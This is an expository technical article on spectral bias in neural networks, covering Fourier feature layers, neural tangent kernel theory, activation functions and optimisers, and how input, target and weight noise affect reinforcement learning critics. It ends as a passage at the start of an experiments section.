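# Spectral bias in neural networks, Fourier features, and robustness to noisy inputs

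## Frequencies, Fourier features and three kinds of noise

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. It appears when networks learn by gradient descent, the standard training method. As a result, a network trained to reproduce a photograph from pixel positions tends to produce a blurred one. A common remedy is to pass the inputs through sines and cosines before they reach the network. The resulting numbers, called Fourier features, have helped in computer graphics, robotics and reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards.

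Changing a network so that it can learn fine detail may also make it react more to small errors in its inputs. To follow fine detail, its output must be able to change a lot over a short distance in its input, and real inputs contain errors, such as a joint sensor reading that is off by half a degree. The increase in sensitivity is not certain, because a network that can learn a steep function may still learn a gentle one.

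### Functions as sums of waves

Over a bounded interval, almost any function that turns up in practice is a sum of sine waves, possibly a very long one. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, built the targets for some of their experiments in this form:

$$\lambda(z)=\sum_i A_i \sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i)$$

Here $z$ runs from 0 to 1. The frequency $k_i$ is the number of full oscillations a wave makes over that interval, the amplitude $A_i$ is its height, and the phase $\varphi_i$ shifts it along $z$.

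The function $f(z)=\sin(2\pi z)+0.2\sin(20\pi z)$ is the sum of a slow wave of frequency 1 and a ripple of frequency 10 with one fifth the amplitude. Between $z=0$ and $z=0.01$, the slow wave rises by 0.063 and the ripple by 0.118, so the ripple accounts for nearly two thirds of the change despite its small amplitude. A wave of frequency $k$ and amplitude $A$ has a maximum slope of $2\pi kA$, so at equal amplitude a wave with ten times the frequency is ten times as steep. A network that had learned only the slow wave would never be wrong by more than 0.2, and near zero an input error of 0.01 would change its output by only about a third as much as it changes $f$.

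A function of many inputs can oscillate quickly as one input changes and slowly as another does. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, use handwritten digits as an example. Each image is a list of 784 pixel brightnesses, which the function maps to a label. The function's frequency along one coordinate measures how fast the output changes as that pixel gets brighter or darker. If the high frequencies are strong, a small change in a pixel might change the output a lot. As an instance of this, Xu and colleagues mention adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

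For images, the word "frequency" also has an older meaning, which is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to its neighbours. A uniformly grey image has only frequency zero, and a sharp edge adds high frequencies. Spectral bias, as Xu and colleagues define it, instead concerns the frequency of the function that maps images to outputs. Either frequency can be high while the other is low. A function that returns the average brightness of an image varies slowly with every pixel, however sharp the image is. A classifier that puts two nearly identical blurred images into different classes varies fast between them, although neither image has any fine detail. *Frequency* without qualification will mean the frequency of the function.

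Some of the confusion comes from the literature. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) notes that researchers have reported networks learning low frequencies before high ones for both kinds of frequency. The two kinds also interact. In *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs perturbed the training labels of image classifiers with sine waves that ran along chosen directions in the space of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classifiers most readily learned waves along the low image frequencies that dominate natural photographs. The two kinds coincide in one setting, where a network takes a pixel's position as input and returns its colour. The function is then the image itself, so fine detail in the picture is high frequency in the function.

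### The network and the Fourier feature layer

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of offsets, giving $Wx+b$. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,u)$, which replaces negative values with zero. A final weighted sum gives the output. The resulting function is continuous and made of flat pieces joined at creases, and ReLU networks can represent every function of this kind, as Rahaman and colleagues note. With enough pieces, a ReLU network can therefore approximate high frequencies as well as low ones. Spectral bias concerns how soon the network learns each frequency during training.

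Training starts from random weights $\theta$ and a loss $L$, often the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the values it should give. Gradient descent repeats one small correction many times:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the network learns a component too slowly, training ends before the network has learned it.

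A Fourier feature layer goes in front of such a network. In the version of Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, it turns an input $v$ into

$$F(v)=\left[\cos(2\pi Bv),\ \sin(2\pi Bv)\right]$$

Each row of the matrix $B$ forms one weighted sum of the inputs, and the layer outputs the cosine and sine of $2\pi$ times that sum. With a single input and a $B$ whose two rows are 1 and 10, the input 0.01 becomes the four numbers 0.998, 0.809, 0.063 and 0.588. The last two are the values of the swell and the ripple from the earlier example, each with amplitude 1. The network can now reproduce $f$ with one weighted sum, by adding the third number to a fifth of the fourth.

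Nobody knows the right frequencies beforehand, so Tancik and colleagues draw the entries of $B$ at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, called the frequency scale. A larger scale means faster oscillation. The features are called *random* Fourier features if $B$ stays fixed, and *learned* Fourier features if gradient descent adjusts $B$ along with the other weights. The main reinforcement learning papers use learned features. Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, train $B$ and also give the network the raw input along with the sines and cosines. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, use only sines, $\sin(Wx+b)$ with a trainable shift $b$, and divide the scale by the number of inputs.

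Conventions also differ on the factor $2\pi$, which *Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), for example, leaves out. A scale of 1 can therefore mean much faster oscillation in one paper than in another.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, receives a state $s$ at each step, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, and chooses an action $a$, such as the forces to apply. It then receives a reward $r$ and moves to the next state $s'$. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

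A value function predicts the return. The form that matters most here, $Q(s,a)$, predicts the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Nobody can supply the true values as training data, so the algorithm makes its own target from the reward it has just observed and its current prediction for what comes next:

$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the best predicted value in the next state is 50. The bootstrapped target is then 50.5. If the prediction of 50 is too high by 10, the target is too high by 9.9. Once the network has fitted that target, the error can spread to the targets of earlier states. Many algorithms slow this spread with a target network, a delayed copy of the value network that computes the targets while the original trains.

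Robots need actions with continuous values, and the usual design for these has two networks. The critic estimates $Q$, and training shifts the actor towards choosing actions for which this estimate is high. After training, the actor runs without the critic, so the critic's design can affect a deployed agent only through what the actor has learned from it.

Algorithms also differ in the data they use. An on-policy algorithm learns only from steps that the current policy has just taken. An off-policy algorithm also reuses old steps, including those taken by earlier versions of the policy, which it keeps in a store called a replay buffer. Off-policy methods need less fresh experience but depend heavily on the value function. Li and Pathak use soft actor-critic, an off-policy method, in their main experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies.

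### Noise in inputs, targets and weights

When a network is called "robust to noise", the noise may be any of three kinds. *Input noise* is random error in what the network receives, such as readings from an imprecise sensor. In reinforcement learning it is called observation noise. *Target noise* is random error in the values the network is trained to output, such as a wrong label on an image or an inaccurate bootstrapped target. *Weight noise* is random error in the weights themselves. Murray and Edwards studied it with analog chips in mind, whose circuits do the network's arithmetic imprecisely.

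The three kinds of noise also have different effects when they are added deliberately during training. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) derives what a network minimises when noise is added to its inputs, weights or targets. Input noise pushes the network towards outputs that vary smoothly with the input, and weight noise towards outputs that vary smoothly with the weights. Weak target noise only adds a constant to the quantity being minimised, so it cannot improve performance on new data. The weights do not adapt to noise that arrives after training, so the slope of the learned function determines how far that noise moves the output.

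Readers can easily mistake a finding about one kind of noise for a finding about another. Rahaman and colleagues report that the low-frequency parts of a trained network are more robust to random changes in the weights than the high-frequency parts. In a separate experiment, they added waves of different frequencies to the training targets. Neither experiment tested noisy inputs.

The swell and ripple show that a network can resist target noise and still be sensitive to input noise. Suppose a network has Fourier features of exactly the right frequencies and trains on many thousands of samples of $f$, each with a random error in its target. It has only a few weights to fit, so the errors average out and it recovers $f$ almost perfectly. Yet near zero, an input error of 0.01 still changes its output by 0.18 because $f$ is so steep there.

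Trained agents have shown a similar pattern. Li and Pathak added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 30 to the bootstrapped targets during training, and agents with learned Fourier features kept more of their performance than agents with ordinary networks. In *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) used the same algorithm and benchmark suite but added noise only at test time, to the agents' observations. After 900,000 training steps on a task in which a four-legged body must run, agents with ReLU critics earned a return of about 400 under medium noise, while agents with Fourier critics earned about 250. The Fourier agents did better than the ReLU agents when there was little noise.

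This comparison is not clean, because Mavor-Parker and colleagues used the sine-only layer, and only in the critic, while Li and Pathak kept the raw input and put Fourier features in both networks. Still, the comparison is reason enough not to accept a result about target noise as evidence about input noise.

### From kernel methods to reinforcement learning

Fourier features began as a way to save computing time. Kernel methods, a family of learning algorithms, measure the similarity between every pair of data points, and the table of similarities becomes unmanageable as the data grow. In 2007 Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the table with random sines and cosines whose products approximate the similarities, and ran a fast linear method on these features. On census data with 18,000 examples, this took 36 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for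 an exact kernel method, and gave a lower error. On forest-cover data with 522,000 examples, it took 71 minutes instead of 44 hours, but the error was 11.6% instead of 2.2%.

Researchers in reinforcement learning used fixed Fourier features before deep networks became common in the field. In *Value Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning Using the Fourier Basis*, Konidaris, Osentoski and Thomas (2011) wrote the value function as a weighted sum of cosines, $\cos(\pi c\cdot x)$, with one cosine for each possible list $c$ of small whole numbers. For a swinging two-link arm with four state variables, the method needed 256 cosines if the whole numbers went up to 3, and 4,096 if they went up to 7. They also gave high-frequency cosines smaller learning rates, so that the agent would learn the general shape of the value function first and refine it later. This is roughly the order of learning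 that others later observed in deep networks, even though it had not been designed into them.

Two groups made that observation at about the same time. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) introduced it as the "F-Principle", short for frequency principle, and Rahaman and colleagues named it spectral bias. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) credits both with finding it independently. Theorists then traced it to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another, though *Spectral methods* (2026) limits that explanation to "certain situations".

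Graphics researchers had found by trial that their networks drew sharper scenes if the coordinates first passed through sine waves. In 2020 Tancik and colleagues identified this trick as a special case of Fourier features and attributed its success to overcoming spectral bias. *Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* reports that random Fourier features have since become a standard tool for physics-informed networks, which learn solutions to the equations of physics.

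Work on Fourier features in deep reinforcement learning followed in 2021 and 2022, with two opposing explanations of why they help. Li and Pathak argue that Fourier features tuned to low frequencies keep the critic from fitting the noise in its bootstrapped targets. If so, the trained critic should be smooth, and small input errors should do little harm. Yang and colleagues argue that the features let the critic fit high-frequency detail in the value function that an ordinary network would learn too late. In that case, the critic should be steep wherever the value function is, and the same errors should matter more.

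## Theory: why ReLU networks learn low frequencies first

Theorists have two main arguments for why an ordinary ReLU network is slow to learn high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues start from the function that the network computes, which has little high-frequency content unless it is steep or has many creases. The other argument uses the neural tangent kernel to work out how fast each part of the error shrinks during training. It gives actual learning times, but only for idealised networks.

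### Flat pieces and creases

With a single input, the graph of a ReLU network is a chain of straight segments. Suppose the slope changes by $s_j$ at the crease $x_j$. The second derivative is then zero along the segments and has a spike of size $s_j$ at each crease. The Fourier transform $\tilde f(k)$ gives the amount of each frequency $k$ in a function. It turns a spike into a wave $e^{-ikx_j}$ of constant size, and it turns each differentiation into a multiplication by $ik$. Going back from the second derivative to the function therefore means dividing by $(ik)^2=-k^2$:

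$$\tilde f(k)=-\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_j s_j\,e^{-ikx_j}$$

Here $k$ is measured in radians rather than full cycles, which changes the constants but not the powers. The magnitude of the sum is at most the total magnitude of the slope changes, so the high-frequency content falls at least as fast as $1/k^2$.

A network can still represent a high-frequency wave if its slope changes enough in total. A zigzag with $k$ peaks of height $A$ has about $2k$ creases, and the slope changes by an amount proportional to $kA$ at each one. The total slope change is therefore proportional to $k^2A$, which is just enough to cancel the $1/k^2$ factor.

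Rahaman and colleagues prove the general version for $d$ inputs, where each flat piece of the function lies over a region with flat faces. To find a region's contribution at frequency $k$, they turn an integral over the region into integrals over its faces, then over the edges of those faces, and so on down to the corners. Each reduction contributes a factor of $1/k$, and the slope of the piece contributes one more. For almost every wave direction, the reduction continues through all $d$ dimensions, so the spectrum falls as $k^{-d-1}$. The exceptions are waves whose crests run parallel to a face. Such a wave is constant along the face, so the reduction stops there. If it stops at the first step, the spectrum falls only as $k^{-2}$, as with a single input.

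With two inputs, doubling the frequency therefore divides the content by about eight in most directions and by about four at right angles to a crease. For the 784-pixel handwritten digits, the exponents are 785 in most directions and 2 at right angles to a crease. A ReLU network can represent high frequencies far more easily across its creases than in any other direction.

These powers hold for every ReLU network, trained or untrained, so they cannot explain an order of learning by themselves. Time comes in through the factor in front of them. According to Rahaman and colleagues, this factor is at most the number of flat pieces times the Lipschitz constant $L_f$, which is the steepest slope anywhere in the function. The weights limit this slope in turn:

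$$L_f\le\prod_{l}\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert$$

The norm $\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer $l$ can stretch a vector, and the product of these norms limits how steep the network can be. Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, so this limit rises gradually, and the network can represent larger high-frequency components only as it rises. With six hidden layers, and so seven weight matrices, a 10% rise in every norm nearly doubles the limit. The argument assumes that the target is steeper than the network is at the start of training.

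An input error of length $\varepsilon$ can change the network's output by at most $L_f\,\varepsilon$, where $L_f$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. Small weights keep $L_f$ small, so they limit the network's sensitivity to input noise, whatever target function it is trained on.

Rahaman and colleagues also argue that a training step removes less of the error at higher frequencies. In the one-input formula, changing a slope $s_j$ changes $\tilde f(k)$ by an amount proportional to $1/k^2$. Moving a crease $x_j$ changes it by an amount proportional to $1/k$, because differentiating $e^{-ikx_j}$ produces a factor of $k$. In general, if the spectrum falls as $k^{-\Delta-1}$ in some direction, with $\Delta$ between 1 and $d$, then its gradient with respect to the weights falls at least as fast as $k^{-\Delta}$. The distance the weights move in a step does not depend on $k$, so the error at frequency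 $k$ changes at a rate of at most order $k^{-\Delta}$.

All of these results set upper limits on how fast a network learns high frequencies, but they don't guarantee any speed at low ones. They describe what happens as $k$ becomes large, so they do not settle whether a network learns frequency 5 before frequency 10. They also give no learning times, as Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*. Theorists use the kernel to find those times.

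### The neural tangent kernel

Let $f$ be the list of a network's outputs on its $n$ training inputs, $y$ the list of targets and $r=f-y$ the residual, or remaining error. With the loss $\frac12\lVert r\rVert^2$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta J^{\top}r$$

The matrix $J$ holds the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. If the step is small, the outputs change by $J\Delta\theta$, and the residual after the step is

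$$r_{t+1}\approx r_t-\eta JJ^{\top}r_t=(I-\eta K)\,r_t,\qquad K=JJ^{\top}$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at inputs $i$ and $j$. It is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so correcting the output at one input also moves the output at the other in the same direction.

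Now suppose that $K$ stays the same throughout training. Repeating the step $t$ times gives

$$r_t\approx(I-\eta K)^t\,r_0\approx e^{-\eta Kt}\,r_0$$

The exponential of a matrix becomes simple in the right coordinates. Since $K$ is symmetric, it has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, which are patterns of error that $K$ only multiplies by a number: $Kv_i=\lambda_iv_i$. Writing the initial residual as a sum of these patterns, $r_0=\sum_ic_iv_i$, gives

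$$r_t\approx\sum_i c_i\,e^{-\eta\lambda_it}\,v_i$$

Each pattern shrinks independently, at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Pattern $i$ takes about $3/(\eta\lambda_i)$ steps to shrink to 5% of its initial size.

An example with two training inputs shows why smooth errors shrink first. Suppose the network's gradient at each input has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the gradient at the other input, because the inputs are close together. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, correcting one also reduces the error in the other, and the matrix of these inner products has eigenvalue $1+0.9=1.9$ for this error pattern. If one output is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the corrections nearly cancel, and the eigenvalue is $1-0.9=0.1$. The shared error therefore decays at 19 times the rate of the alternating one.

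A larger learning rate $\eta$ speeds up every pattern by the same factor, so this gap remains. Once $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue grows instead of shrinking.

For networks of finite width, the equations are approximations. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves a version with explicit conditions for networks with one hidden layer. After $T$ steps, the error within the group of patterns whose eigenvalues are at least $\lambda$ is at most $2(1-\lambda)^T$ times its initial size, plus a small constant. This holds for any target, even one with very high frequencies outside the group. The theorem requires a wider network and more examples as $\lambda$ gets smaller, so a fairly narrow network can learn the low-frequency part of a target even if it never fits the rest.

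### Why the patterns are waves on a circle

So far, nothing in the kernel argument mentions frequency. The link is clearest for inputs spaced evenly around a circle. For a wide network with random starting weights, the kernel there depends only on the angle between two inputs, so $K_{ij}=\kappa(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, and each row of the matrix is a shifted copy of the row above. Applying $K$ to the wave $\cos(k\theta)$ gives, at angle $\theta_i$,

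$$\sum_u\kappa(u)\cos(k\theta_i-ku)=\Big(\sum_u\kappa(u)\cos(ku)\Big)\cos(k\theta_i)$$

The sum runs over the angles $u$ between input $i$ and all the inputs. The sine terms cancel because $\kappa(u)=\kappa(-u)$. This leaves the same wave multiplied by a number, so cosine waves are eigenvectors, and so are sine waves. The eigenvalue for frequency $k$ is the amount of that frequency in the kernel.

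Basri and colleagues work out these eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, of which they train only the inner weights. The kernel is

$$\kappa(u)=\frac{1}{4\pi}(\cos u+1)(\pi-|u|)$$

which is a broad hump with a crease at $u=0$. As in the one-input Fourier formula, a crease produces a decay of $1/k^2$. The exact eigenvalue is $1/(\pi^2k^2)$ for odd frequencies from 3 upwards, and very nearly the same for even ones.

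If the eigenvalues fell exactly as $1/k^2$, frequency 10 would take 100 times as long to learn as frequency 1. When the error at frequency 1 had fallen to 5%, the error at frequency 10 would still be 97%. With the exact eigenvalues, frequency 10 takes about 217 times as long as frequency 1, because frequency 1 has an unusually large eigenvalue. Frequency 20 takes about four times as long as frequency 10, which matches $1/k^2$.

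To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on single waves and counted the steps until the error fell to 5%. The number of steps grew with frequency $k$ as $k^{1.94}$, both for a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 neurons and for one with five hidden layers of 256 neurons each. For a ten-layer network with skip connections, it grew as $k^{2.11}$. At the lowest frequencies, the networks learned somewhat more slowly than predicted, which the researchers attributed to the random starting weights.

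The result depends on the offsets $b$, which earlier theory had left out. Without them, a network with one hidden layer cannot represent any odd frequency above 1 on the circle, even a low one such as 3. Each neuron computes $\max(0,w\cdot x)=\frac12(w\cdot x+|w\cdot x|)$. The first term is a wave of frequency 1, and the second has the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies. Basri and colleagues fitted such a network to 51 points from a wave of frequency 3. The network matched every point by combining even frequencies, but it was badly wrong between the points.

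The eigenvalues also limit the error on new data. For a target with amplitudes $\alpha_k$ and $n$ examples, Basri and colleagues derive a bound of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\pi\sum_k\alpha_k^2k^2}{n}}$$

A wave of ten times the frequency thus needs a hundred times as many examples for the same guarantee. The sum $\sum_k\alpha_k^2k^2$ is, up to a constant, the average squared slope of the target, which also determines how far small random input errors move the target's value on average. In this setting, functions that need more examples for the same guarantee are therefore also more sensitive to input noise.

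### More inputs, more layers

On a sphere, spherical harmonics take the place of sine waves, with degree in place of frequency. If the inputs cover the sphere evenly, the kernel again depends only on the angle between two inputs, and the harmonics are its eigenvectors.

Papers state the eigenvalue decay in terms of a dimension $d$, but they define $d$ differently. Cao and colleagues place inputs with $d+1$ coordinates on the sphere and find eigenvalues of at least order $k^{-d-1}$ when the degree $k$ is much larger than $d$. A later paper from Basri's group uses $d$ coordinates and gives learning times of order $k^d$. If $D$ is the number of coordinates, both results give a learning time of order $k^D$, which is $k^2$ on a circle and $k^3$ on an ordinary sphere. For networks with offsets on the ordinary sphere, Basri and colleagues measured exponents of 2.87 with one hidden layer and 3.13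 with ten. The exponent $-d-1$ also appears in the theorem by Rahaman and colleagues, but there it describes the spectrum of a function, not an eigenvalue of the kernel.

When inputs have hundreds of coordinates and targets have low degree, as is often the case with real data, Cao and colleagues give a lower bound of order $d^{-k+1}$ on the rate at which a network learns components of degree $k$ in $d$ coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the guaranteed rate for degree 4 is about 10,000 times lower than for degree 2. The number of examples also limits learning, because $n$ examples cannot determine more than $n$ independent harmonics, and there are 5,049 of degree 2 in 100 coordinates. In an experiment with ten coordinates, Cao and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 hidden neurons on a mixture of degrees 1, 2 and 4. It learned them in that order, even when the higher degrees had larger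 amplitudes.

In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) computed the kernels of networks of different depths and found that the eigenvalues decay with the same exponents at high frequencies. At low frequencies, the eigenvalues of deep networks decay more slowly than those of shallow networks, so a deep network should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as frequencies 1 to 5.

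### Where the training data lie

Training data rarely cover their range evenly. For a density $p$ that is constant within each of several arcs of the circle, Basri and colleagues show that the eigenfunctions $f$ of the kernel satisfy

$$f''(x)=-\frac{p}{\pi\lambda}f(x)$$

The solutions on an arc with density $p$ are waves whose frequency $k$ satisfies $k^2=p/(\pi\lambda)$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is therefore proportional to $p/k^2$, and the learning time to $k^2/p$. The network learns frequency 2 on one arc in the same time as frequency 1 on an arc with a quarter of the density. The sparsest arc determines how long the network takes to learn a wave over the whole circle.

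They tested this on three arcs with densities in the ratio 1:2:4 and measured learning speeds in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. The agreement was poorer on an ordinary sphere, where the network learned only 2.99 times as fast on one half as on the other, despite four times the density. They attribute this discrepancy to the random choice of sample points. Their formula remains a conjecture for inputs with more than two coordinates.

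Uneven data density weakens early stopping, a popular defence against target noise that ends training before the network has fitted the high frequencies. By the time a network has learned a slow signal where data are sparse, it may already have fitted fast noise where they are dense. A reinforcement learning agent's replay buffer is likely to have uneven density because the agent visits some states far more often than others.

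The bias itself persists when the data is uneven. Cao and colleagues found that their networks still learned low-degree components faster when one half of the sphere held three quarters of the data, and also when the inputs came from a mixture of three Gaussians. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) contains a proof of the bias for non-uniform data that does not require the density to be piecewise constant.

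The bias also depends on the shape of the region the data occupy. Suppose the inputs lie along a curve that covers a distance $v$ in the input space for every unit of an underlying variable $z$. A network that oscillates $k$ times per unit of distance along the curve then oscillates $kv$ times per unit of $z$. A long, winding curve therefore lets a network vary quickly with $z$ while varying slowly with its inputs. Rahaman and colleagues derived the general relation and found that the bias weakened on more winding curves.

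### Activation functions and starting weights

*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) studies ReLU networks with one input and $n$ neurons whose creases sit at fixed, evenly spaced points. Gradient descent adjusts only the output weights, so how fast the network learns each pattern depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix of the overlaps between every pair of neurons. A ReLU is nonzero everywhere to the right of its crease, so neighbouring neurons compute almost the same function, and the network can produce fast oscillations only through the small differences between them. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows as $n^4$, so with ten times as many neurons, the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds is 10,000 times as large.

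The fourth power differs from the $1/k^2$ on the circle because the two calculations assume that different weights are trained. When only the outer weights are trained, the kernel combines pairs of ReLU functions, each with a spectrum that falls as $k^{-2}$, so the kernel's spectrum falls as $k^{-4}$. Training the inner weights brings in the derivative of the ReLU, a step function whose spectrum falls only as $k^{-1}$, so the kernel's spectrum falls as $k^{-2}$.

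Hong and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a hat, a function that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. If each hat is about as wide as the spacing between neurons, it overlaps only with its neighbours, and the ratio of the eigenvalues stays bounded however many neurons there are. They then trained networks with 8,000 neurons on $\sin x+\sin 3x+\sin 5x$, adjusting all the weights. The networks with ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, showed the usual bias, but the hat network did not. However, the hat network's initial random weights had a standard deviation of 0.8, and the others' had 0.1. Larger inner weights squeeze an activation function horizontally, which raises its frequencies, so this experiment alone does not show how much of the difference came from the hat.

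*Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* takes a similar approach but keeps the ReLU. Multiplying each ReLU by a hat-shaped window confines it to a short stretch of the input. For ordinary regression, this reduces the ratio between the learning rates of the fastest- and slowest-learned patterns from 190,000 to 4.5 at the same model size. The benefit persisted when the hidden layer was also trained.

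The windows did not have this effect when the loss compared slopes, as it does when networks are trained to solve physical equations. A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, so a squared loss on slopes weights each frequency $k$ by $k^2$. With the windows in place, the network learned high frequencies first, and the gap between fast and slow patterns still grew with the size of the model. The usual bias toward low frequencies therefore also depends on a loss that compares values.

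Local functions can make a network more sensitive to noise in its inputs. A hat function that is $n$ times as narrow as another of the same height is $n$ times as steep, and the architecture no longer biases the network toward functions with small slopes.

Smooth activations can strengthen the bias. The ReLU's spectrum falls no faster than $k^{-2}$ because of its kink, while the spectrum of tanh eventually falls exponentially. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, use this to find functions that describe how quantities at different points of a physical system are related. Infinitely many functions satisfy the constraints they impose, which are a symmetry equation, the behaviour at one end and a single known value. Small networks with smooth activations learned functions within a few per cent of the known answers, whereas ReLU networks gave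 less smooth functions and worse results. This is evidence about which function a network learns when the constraints allow many, and only indirectly about the order in which it learns frequencies.

Whether a network shows spectral bias depends on more than the smoothness of its activation function. *Understanding the dynamics of the frequency bias in neural networks* (Molina, Petrache and colleagues, 2024) gives the kernel of very wide networks with one hidden layer, which depends only on the activation function and the distribution of the starting weights. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier kernel analysis in which networks with a smooth S-shaped activation showed no spectral bias, given suitable starting weights. Hong and colleagues also observed the bias in networks that use a sine as the activation. The reason is clear in their simplified model, where only the shift $t$ varies between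 neurons. Every $\sin(x+t)$ is a weighted sum of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, so the network contains a single frequency, and sine waves help only if their frequencies vary.

### The optimiser

The residual equation assumed plain gradient descent. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, repeat the derivation for methods that rescale the gradient to compensate for the curvature of the loss. The Levenberg–Marquardt method changes the weights by

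$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,(\mu I+J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}r$$

and a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ then shrinks at a rate proportional to $\lambda/(\mu+\lambda)$ instead of $\lambda$. Take eigenvalues of 1 for frequency 1 and 0.01 for frequency 10, and set $\mu=0.01$. The rates become 0.99 and 0.5, so frequency 10 takes only twice as long, compared with 100 times as long under gradient descent. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the method turns into the Gauss–Newton method, under which all patterns shrink at the same rate. The exceptions are those with eigenvalues below a small numerical cut-off, which the method never learns.

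Such methods have to solve a large system of equations at every step. Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, needs much less computation and gives each weight its own learning rate, but it ignores the interactions between weights. Jiang and colleagues note that the network therefore still learns the slow patterns relatively slowly.

A network that learns all frequencies at the same rate also fits high-frequency noise in the targets as soon as it fits the signal. On handwritten digits, training with Levenberg–Marquardt shortened the delay before a network did well on new images, but the final accuracy was lower than with ordinary optimisers. Switching to an ordinary optimiser later in training restored the accuracy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that curvature-based methods such as Levenberg–Marquardt keep the network too close to the regime in which the kernel is constant.

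### Limits of the theory

The kernel is strictly constant only in the limit of infinite width, and the proofs for finite networks require enormous widths. Basri and colleagues build on a theorem by Arora and colleagues that requires a width proportional to $n^7$, which for 1,000 examples is $10^{21}$ before any other factors. Basri and colleagues' version for deep networks requires $n^{24}$. These conditions are sufficient but evidently not necessary, since networks with 256 neurons per layer followed the $k^2$ law closely. However, those networks were learning single waves on a circle, which is close to the most favourable task for the theory.

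A constant kernel also means that the features, the functions computed by the hidden neurons, hardly change during training. This is called lazy training. In practical networks the features often do change, and Basri and colleagues cite results in which kernel models do somewhat worse than the networks they are meant to describe. When the features change, so do the kernel's eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and a pattern that was learned slowly at first may be learned quickly later. Jiang and colleagues describe convergence outside the lazy regime as largely an open question, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to lazy training. The analysis by Hong and colleagues holds at any width but keeps the inner weights fixed. The Fourier theorem of Rahaman and colleagues needs neither assumption but gives only upper limits.

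The link between large eigenvalues and low frequencies is secure only when the argument can use the symmetry of a circle or sphere, or when the input density is simple enough to allow an explicit solution. With many input dimensions, even the meaning of frequency becomes doubtful. Hong and colleagues point out that the number of examples needed to tell low-frequency waves apart grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. No collection of 784-pixel images is close to large enough. They replace waves with the eigenfunctions of a smoothing operation on the data, which vary slowly or quickly from one example to its neighbours. This is a reasonable substitute, but results about these eigenfunctions are not literally results about sine waves.

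Finally, both arguments assume a fixed target. Bootstrapped targets move during training, which adds a term to the residual equation, so the error at a given frequency may not shrink at the rate set by its eigenvalue.

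## Experiments: how the bias shows up in trained networks

The theory gives exact learning times only for idealised networks and simple inputs, so researchers have had to test the order of learning in ordinary networks by experiment. Rahaman and colleagues first trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They used 200 evenly spaced training points between 0 and 1, which gave even the fastest wave four points per cycle. Every 100 steps, they computed the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided each wave's strength in the output by its strength in the target.

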